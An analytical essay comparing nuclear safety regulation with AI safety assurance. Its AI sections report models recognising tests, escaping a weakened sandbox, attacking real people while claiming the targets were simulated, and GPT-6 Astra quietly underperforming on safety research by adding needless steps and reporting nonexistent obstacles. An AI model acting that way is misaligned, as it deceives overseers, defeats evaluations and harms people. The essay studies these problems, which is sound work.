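Models now often say they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, challenged its testers or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both voiced suspicion of being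 evaluated more often than any of its other recent models. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), Anthropic wrote that this "challenges our ability to assess how they will act in real-world settings", and it expects the problem to grow.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with the 13 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, because a model can wonder whether it is being tested without challenging anyone, and may decide that the situation is real.

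OpenAI has the same difficulty. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests of the model much less useful. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, showed still more signs of recognising tests, according to the OpenAI document that Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

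Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The model may have greatly improved, or part of the drop may have come from it getting better at recognising tests.

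In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it fails to recognise the test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises and m the rate at which it misbehaves in the others. The tester sees a rate of

(1 − r) × m.

If the tester sees 3 per cent, then m is 6 per cent when the model recognises half the tests, 30 per cent when it recognises nine in ten, and 100 per cent when it recognises 97 in 100. A low score from a model that recognises nearly every test is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour in real use. Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and attempts to examine the model's internal workings.

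The worst case is an assumption, and one experiment suggests that it was far from true of Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations, it mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more in some cases. But it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognizing tests explained only part of its improvement.

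Suspicion of a test can also make behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task, during an AISI test where it had deliberately been given internet access. In simulated repeats, the model frequently gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that it thinks the situation is simulated.

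This makes a bounding case hard to construct. A reactor analyst can tolerate a large error if it is pessimistic, but when a model reacts to signs that it is being tested, nobody knows in advance whether the result will be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### The same work under two descriptions

A model's behavior can also depend on the apparent purpose of its work. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing oddly poor work on AI safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles. One researcher's project made no progress for days until they switched to another model.

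OpenAI then wrote programming tasks in two versions, one described as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the versions differed only in the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 per cent in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

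OpenAI looked for the source of the gap by leaving out more and more of the runs:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those in which Astra wrote that it would secretly hold back help | 4.7 |
| Also those in which it expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts explain much of the underperformance, although the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra finds such tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 per cent. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities.

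In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently and openly refused to take part. In MIRI's terms, an open refusal is an evident failure and Astra's quiet underperformance is a hidden one. Astra and the Claude models came from different companies, so this comparison doesn't show that open refusal turned into quiet underperformance.

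OpenAI's records of Astra's training are better evidence. The gap was close to zero when reinforcement learning began and grew to 6 points during it. In certain tests, one of the automated graders used in training scored quiet underperformance higher than either open refusal or full help. MIRI's essay describes this kind of pressure, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the gap.

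The study is also relevant to the argument from limited capability, on which METR's review of Anthropic's risk report mainly relied. A model that quietly underperforms will look less capable than it is. Changing a few names and comments was enough to make Astra underperform, so it did not need to recognise a test to do so.

The paired tasks still let OpenAI measure a failure that had been hard to see, and other developers can copy the method. But the method requires someone to suspect which description matters, and in this case staff did because they had already noticed the poor work.

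### The design basis threat

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with opponents who can study a plant's defences and plan around them. Besides its design basis accidents, an American power reactor has a "design basis threat", a defined attacker that the plant must be able to repel. The NRC's staff draw on intelligence about what terrorists and other criminals have done and could do, and the commissioners decide how much of that threat a private guard force should have to resist.

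The published rule describes trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive in several groups and have help from someone inside. The rule also covers bombs in vehicles or boats and attacks on the plant's computers. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and many other details secret.

Guards don't have to predict the attackers' plan. The plant's staff identify "target sets", combinations of equipment whose loss would seriously damage the fuel, and the guards must keep at least one item in each set working. The attackers can change their route, weapons and timing, but they still have to defeat at least one of the three safety functions.

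The NRC has revised the design basis threat mainly after attacks and intrusions. In February 1993, a man drove a car through a gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building. Later that month, terrorists exploded a van under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the threat in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered immediate security improvements, and in April 2003 it required plants to defend against a stronger threat. In 2005 Congress told the NRC to write a new rule, which it finished in 2007.

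Critics thought this did not go far enough. According to press reports, the old threat had about three outside attackers and the new one had fewer than twice as many, but 19 men carried out the September 2001 attacks. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California group, petitioned for a larger force and for steel shields against aircraft. The NRC declined to include hijacked airliners in the threat, which it considered a matter for the government, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009. That year the NRC required designers of new reactors to assess a large airliner crash, but classed such a crash as beyond the design basis.

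In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had defined the threat that plants must defend against. It reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the industry objected, which gave the impression that the choice depended on what companies thought they could afford to resist. A 1967 rule also exempts American plants from defending themselves against an enemy state. Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine in March 2022 showed that states do attack nuclear plants.

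The design basis threat is therefore a poor example of a worst case. It marks where the plant owner's responsibility ends and the government's begins. An AI regulator could usefully draw a similar line for human attackers by requiring a model to withstand a team with a stated level of skill, time and computing power. Testers would still have to imagine the attackers' methods, as nuclear testers do when they stage mock attacks on power stations, but they would have no equivalent of the target sets that identify what attackers must reach.

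### When the adapting part is the product

The mock attacks also show that nuclear plants react to being tested, because people work in them. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office found that plants had used more guards in these exercises than they normally had on duty. The same year, guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, saw the plans for a mock attack beforehand, and the Energy Department's inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable. An employee who intends to sabotage a reactor will also behave well during an inspection.

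Regulators accept this because the plant limits what one person can do. In August 2014, someone at the Doel plant in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from a turbine, badly damaging it. The reactor shut down automatically and released no radioactive material, but it was out of service for months. The culprit, whom the police never identified, could wreck a turbine but could not increase the decay heat, and the systems for removing that heat did not depend on the turbine's oil.

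A developer can treat a model as a possible saboteur in the same way and limit its access. But a power station can restrict its staff severely because the reactor makes the heat, whereas an AI model does the useful work itself.

Nuclear plants also guard against insiders by having employees watch one another, on the assumption that two people are unlikely to share a bad intention. The assumption is weaker for a thousand agents running the same model, because they share its faults. A developer can use a different model as the watcher, but models from different companies had similar faults in the AISI experiments. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening.

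The estimate of the attacker's strength is the hardest part to copy. The NRC can learn about terrorists from past attacks, and terrorists' abilities stay within human limits. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, suggests that evaluators could measure how well a model can conceal bad aims, and use the result to decide how far to trust a test that finds no problems. This resembles a design basis threat, but evaluators would need the cooperation of the model they are guarding against, and would have to repeat the measurement for each new model.

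Developers do have some advantages over a plant's security manager. They can copy a model, put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time. They can return it to the middle of an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Unlike a manager with a suspicious employee, they can also interfere with its internal workings, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment.

Of the differences considered so far, this one best fits the definition of a difference in kind. Engineers can apply test results for reactor equipment to real use, but AI developers could not do the same with their results just by running more of the usual tests. Training models on those tests could make the results less informative. A better understanding of what happens inside models might remove the difference, but the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is only a start, because the researchers could suppress only the signs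 of test recognition they had found.

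## Whether safety can be shown without a complete list

Nuclear engineers could accept an incomplete list of accidents partly because they had other protections. Some of these protect against a loss of cooling or a melted core whatever the cause, and regulators have added more of them over the years. If AI developers could build similar protections, it might matter less that nobody can list every way a general-purpose model can fail or fully trust its tests.

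### Protection against any cause

The IAEA divides defence in depth at a reactor into five levels:

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent upsets | Cautious design and good construction |
| 2 | Correct upsets early | Automatic controls that return the plant to normal |
| 3 | Control design basis accidents | Emergency cooling |
| 4 | Limit the damage in worse accidents | Portable pumps |
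| 5 | Protect people if radioactive material escapes | Evacuation |

Engineers design the third level around the accident list. The fourth and fifth depend on it much less, since a town can use the same evacuation plan whatever happened at the plant. But the levels have to be independent, and the tsunami at Fukushima disabled several at once.

After Fukushima, the NRC told owners to assume that every reactor on a site had lost its alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, for as long as it took to restore them. Owners did not have to explain how this could happen. Staff would first rely on batteries and on pumps driven by the reactor's steam. They would then connect portable pumps and generators kept at the plant. Finally, they would call for more equipment from two national depots, near Memphis and Phoenix, which can deliver within 24 hours.

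The portable equipment still has to survive whatever caused the accident. Under the industry's guide, owners therefore check whether its storage would protect it from earthquakes, floods, high winds, ice and snow, and extreme heat. This is another list of causes, though a short one. In 2019, when the commission made its order a permanent rule, it voted three to two to drop a draft provision requiring owners to protect the equipment against newly recalculated floods and earthquakes.

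The IAEA's design requirements of 2012 go further for new plants. They require designers to plan for some accidents outside the design basis, called "design extension conditions". Some involve several failures at once, such as the loss of the grid and all the emergency generators. Others begin with a core that has already melted. Designers can analyse these accidents with realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions, but they must still keep any release of radioactive material within acceptable limits.

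The EPR, a European design with reactors in China, Finland and France, has a "core catcher" to hold molten fuel that escapes a broken reactor vessel. The fuel would spread over about 170 square metres, in a layer thin enough for water to cool. The engineers had to work out how hot and heavy the molten core could be, but they did not need to know what would make it melt.

Some accidents, such as an explosion that opens the containment early on, are too severe for any equipment to cope with. The IAEA wants designers to "practically eliminate" these, which means showing that they are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Overlooking one of these accidents would be especially serious because the plant has no later defence against it.

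*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an even narrower approach from the US Navy. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme meant to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the submarine can recover from flooding. Inspectors require evidence they can verify, such as tests of materials, so they don't accept probability estimates for certification. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Engineers in the programme do list hazards, but a leak from any cause threatens the same two functions.

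People who use AI can take similar precautions. A company that backs up its database separately every night can restore it whether an AI agent deleted it because of a bug, a trick or a misunderstanding, losing at most a day's work. It can also cancel every password the agent holds. But nobody can make customers' records secret again after an agent has published them, or take back instructions for a weapon after an agent has given them out. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of a reactor's three safety functions, which prevent nearly all serious harm if they keep working.

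### Choosing accidents by risk assessment

The standard American accident list was written for large water-cooled reactors and fits other designs badly. A reactor cooled by liquid sodium, for example, runs at close to atmospheric pressure and has no high-pressure cooling water to lose. The NRC wrote in its July 2026 proposal that the traditional events can have limited applicability even to newer water-cooled designs. Engineers therefore have to rebuild part of the list when the technology changes.

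A new set of rules, Part 53, lets them do this more systematically. The NRC completed it in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can choose between Part 53 and the older rules. The lawyer Tison Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that probabilistic risk assessment mostly supplements the older rules but is central to the new ones. The NRC has kept revising Part 53. The July proposal would amend it, and the NRC has completed another rule that lets applicants use earlier government authorisations of demonstration reactors.

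Under *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, an applicant must search systematically for equipment failures, human errors and outside hazards that could threaten the safety functions. The applicant can use a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic method or both, and the results help it choose which events to analyse.

Part 53 keeps design basis accidents. The applicant picks them from events that could cause doses above the limits if nothing stopped them, and analyzes each one until the plant reaches a safe and stable state. The analysis must still use pessimistic assumptions and rely only on safety-grade equipment and certain human actions.

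Guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 for advanced reactors, for example, sorts accident sequences by frequency. Those expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years count as design basis events. Rarer ones count as beyond the design basis, and analysts can generally leave out any below 5 in 10 million per year. The result depends on how finely analysts divide the sequences. An accident with a frequency of 2 in a million per year would be included, but if analysts split it into ten equally likely variants, each would be at 2 in 10 million and could be left out. Analysts are therefore supposed to group similar sequences into families.

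Analysts cannot use a risk assessment to select an accident that nobody has thought of, because the assessment has no frequency for it. Part 53 deals with this indirectly. Applicants must evaluate their defence in depth as well as their list of accidents, and owners must update the analysis at least every five years to account for changes to the plant and its performance.

The list can also get shorter. The July proposal would sort events under the older rules by how often their initiating events occur, and the NRC expects this could remove some as not credible. The agency first considered adding accidents such as the loss of all alternating-current power to the design basis, but decided that separate, less strict rules had dealt with them adequately.

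### Shared faults in digital controls

Reactor regulators faced a problem more like AI's when safety systems began to use computers. Engineers protect a reactor against breakdowns by duplicating its safety equipment, often with four sets of sensors and logic. If all four sets run the same program, one programming error can disable them all at once.

In November 1994, a controller at the Turkey Point plant in Florida did not respond to an emergency signal during a test. The fault was in the software that the controller used to test itself, and other controllers at the plant shared it. Such an error is present from the first day, rather than developing through wear, and has no effect until particular inputs arrive. Years of reliable operation are therefore weak evidence that software has no such errors.

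Canadian regulators had faced the problem in the late 1980s at Darlington, an Ontario plant whose two shutdown systems both relied on computers. They consulted David Parnas, the critic of missile-defence software. Reviewers wrote mathematical tables describing what the programs were supposed to do and compared them with the code. The programs were small enough for people to do this by hand, although it was slow and expensive. The regulators let the plant start on condition that the owner later rewrite the software.

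Under a policy the NRC adopted in 1993, an applicant assumes, for each accident on its list, that the shared software has failed, and shows that a sufficiently different backup can still protect the plant. The applicant doesn't have to find the errors that could cause the failure. The backup can be of lower quality than safety-grade equipment. Operators must also have displays and manual controls that don't depend on the same computers. In 2023, the commission broadened the policy to let applicants use risk assessment to justify other kinds of protection.

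The IAEA's 2016 guide to reactor controls recommends that designers analyse failures that could affect several systems at once and use diverse equipment to deal with them. Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which started up in 1995, has one protection system that uses software and another that uses magnetic logic elements and no software.

Regulators also distrust claims of very low failure rates for software. One international standard suggests claiming no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single software-based system, however carefully it was built. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 successful tests would support that figure. Running that many tests is feasible for a protection system because its inputs come from a known set of sensors and engineers can simulate realistic emergencies.

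These methods work best when software fails by doing nothing, since engineers can assume that a system has stopped working and check whether the rest of the plant can keep it safe. Wrong actions by software are harder to analyze because there may be many to consider.

### Learned software in a power station

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the views of the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC) on AI. AI here means systems that learn from data, from image recognition to large language models. The paper is a good test of the two views in this debate because these agencies have spent decades deciding what counts as evidence that a plant is safe.

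They wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" within a larger system. They also thought that most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. Existing checks on ordinary software might not find all the errors, and if a system kept learning in use, earlier test results could quickly go out of date.

The regulators recommended that nuclear plants using AI put it inside simpler systems that limit its inputs and what it can do. If every permitted output is safe, an unexpected failure inside the AI may have no serious consequences.

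In the notation used earlier, let u be a command from the AI, U the set of commands that a simple controller will pass on, and x the condition of the plant. Engineers have to show that

q(x, u) ≤ L for every u in U and every x in which the AI is allowed to operate.

They can then assume that the AI always gives the worst permitted command, so they don't need to know how likely it is to fail. Suppose an AI adjusts the flow of water to a steam generator, and a controller keeps the flow within 2 per cent of its normal value (an invented figure). If the plant is safe anywhere in that range, the reason for a bad command doesn't matter.

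The engineers have to define U carefully. Each flow in the range may be safe by itself, but an AI that switched between the two ends every second could wear out a valve, so the controller also has to limit how quickly the flow can change. Limiting commands doesn't protect the plant when the AI does nothing but should have acted.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give an example of a harm that is easy to miss. An AI analyses maintenance records for a plant's turbine, which is not safety equipment, and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down more often, each shutdown can trigger a reactor shutdown, and the reactor's protection system has to work more often. Suppose it fails once in 10,000 demands and normally faces one demand a year (these numbers are also invented). If the AI's advice raises that to three a year, the expected frequency of a failed shutdown rises from once in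 10,000 years to

3 × 1/10,000 ≈ once in 3,300 years,

although nobody has touched the protection system. A person checking whether the AI could directly command anything dangerous would find nothing wrong.

The paper also warns against relying too much on human supervisors. Operators can memorise the logic of an ordinary control circuit and notice when it misbehaves, but they can't do this with most modern AI. An operator may also stop checking the AI after months of good advice. And if several plants use the same AI system, they may share its faults, as four computers running the same program would.

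The regulators thought failure in some applications could have such serious consequences that using AI at all would be very hard to justify. They were more relaxed about others, such as using AI to handle radioactive material in a sealed glove box. This might slightly increase the risk of damaging the box but spare workers a good deal of radiation. Plants have started with easier uses. Diablo Canyon in California, for instance, began introducing a generative AI tool in late 2024 to help staff search its documents.

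The paper gives some support to the view that the difference is one of kind. These regulators had long experience with reactors and decades of experience with digital controls, but they still could not list an AI component's failures or estimate how often it would fail. They hoped that new design and analysis techniques might eventually make AI reliable enough for high-consequence uses, and did not suggest that more years of operation would be enough.

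People who see a difference of degree can point out that the regulators licensed ordinary software without a complete list of its bugs. Once an AI has a narrow job, engineers can likewise limit what it does without first understanding how it works.

I would put more weight on where the bound comes from.

Engineers can calculate what the water and fuel will do, so they know which flows of water are safe even when they don't know how the AI will behave. An AI that gives legal advice or writes software for strangers has no such well-understood system around it. The paper is also a statement of principles, and it notes that the industry had little experience of using AI in safety roles, so it is better evidence of what regulators might accept than of what works.

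### Capability thresholds

Developers of general-purpose AI can't restrict a model to a few safe outputs without making it much less useful. Several companies have instead adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. If a model is below the thresholds, they can argue that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

A short list of dangerous abilities replaces the accident list. In April 2025, OpenAI's list had three: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable is convenient for testers, but it excludes hazards that nobody has yet learned to measure. OpenAI kept a separate list of abilities that might matter but did not meet all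 the conditions.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation) and calls on companies to look for others, much as Canada's nuclear regulator did with reactor designers.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise the companies' policies for using broad risk levels and covering too few ways harm could occur. The policies are based mainly on what a model can be shown to do now, so they deal poorly with sudden improvements and abilities that are dangerous only in combination. They also tend to treat further scaling as the default and to rely on the companies' own tests.

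Thresholds also work differently from the limits in reactor licensing. A reactor must stay below its limit on cladding temperature even in an accident, whereas an AI company may release a model that has crossed a threshold, as long as it adds the promised safeguards. Safety then depends on whether those safeguards work.

Testing for the abilities on a list will not reveal that one is missing. People would have to discover the omission through research, outside testing or an incident. For example, Anthropic was already testing Claude models' hacking skills, but the problem in the 2026 hacking tests was how recklessly the models used those skills.

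### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, into smaller claims, each supported by arguments and evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers began to adapt them in earnest in 2024.

Touzet and colleagues explain that people who write safety cases look for the minimum evidence needed for a credible argument that a system is safe, and do not try to list every way it could fail. These writers also look for "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument wrong. A reviewer who finds a new defeater may have found a hazard that was left out of the safety case.

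If a model can't write working attack software, its developer doesn't need to list all the people who might ask for some, which can save a lot of work. But the argument for safety often still depends on a smaller claim of completeness, such as that the developer has identified all the important hazards.

That claim has to be very secure. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims, and reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as

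20 × 1 per cent = 20 per cent.

Guaranteeing total doubt below 0.1 per cent without assuming that the claims are independent would require 99.995 per cent confidence in each.

Specialists who study safety cases in other industries think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most AI safety cases address only whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, they write, engineers make an aircraft safe through decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to start a safety case before training and update it until they retire the model.

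Their main tool for tracking hazards is a hazard log, a running record of each known hazard, what the developer has done about it and what risk remains. Such a log might have helped with Mythos 5 by giving Anthropic's staff a place to record the released version's slightly worse alignment results and return to them.

Developers still have to find the hazards they record in a log, however, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events developers should include. Their worked example covers two events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping with weapons of mass destruction. They also expect that methods for proving software correct will be hard to apply to large neural networks.

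The comparison with aviation has another weakness. An aircraft designer can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing, but an AI developer who removes dangerous material from the training data has to test the finished model to see how much difference it made. Evidence from earlier stages would still help, but much of it would depend on the same imperfect tests.

Safety cases can also go badly wrong in established industries. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". People had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

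The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that supports them, and should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. Some AI researchers have similarly proposed that regulators review a "risk case" against a model alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This history is useful, but it is a weak objection to the AI proposal, because a critic rewarded for finding omissions seems more likely to find them than an author who hopes there are none.

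### Risk assessment adapted from reactors

Wisakanto and colleagues try to build such a list for AI by adapting the method Rasmussen's team used for reactors. They replace its inventory of equipment with a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, and what tools and access it has. Assessors look for hazards in each category, then trace each hazard forward to possible harms and work backward from serious harms to find causes they missed.

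They put severity and likelihood into broad bands because there is too little history to justify precise figures. According to Touzet and colleagues, the likelihood of a harmful scenario is the product of three probabilities:

P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone does).

Suppose, for illustration, that assessors put these at 50, 10 and 1 per cent. Multiplying them gives 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. If the last two figures could each be ten times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 20. The formula covers only misuse, so assessors would need a different one for a model that causes harm without anyone intending it.

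Some of these probabilities have to come from expert judgement. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. The experts' estimates connect a test score to a real danger, but only for a step that somebody has already included in the scenario.

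The method makes omissions easier to notice, because an outsider can see which combinations of abilities and access the assessors considered and what they assumed about each. People could in principle list all the tools and access they deliberately give a model, but nobody can list all its abilities. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, could start with every significant source of radioactivity in a plant.

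Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can guarantee safety. For risks that nobody knows about or understands, they recommend repeated assessments and an ample safety margin, but it is hard to say how large a margin would be enough. They compare modern AI to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The comparison overstates the problem for most current models, whose parameters stay fixed between updates, although their behaviour can change greatly with the instructions and tools they receive.

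Touzet and colleagues reviewed five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can offer such strong guarantees for today's opaque models, and want more research into provably safe AI systems. They also concede that it is difficult to list every scenario because AI is general-purpose, so assessors have to concentrate on the most important ones.

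Lewis and colleagues considered such a selection good enough if the missing accidents carried less risk than the listed ones. Suppose an AI risk assessor listed only the invented scenario above and missed another, equally harmful one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Counting the missed scenario would triple the total risk if the listed scenario's estimated probability of 1 in 2,000 was right. It would add only 2 per cent if the listed scenario's true probability was 1 in 20, and multiply the total by about 200 if it was 1 in 200,000.
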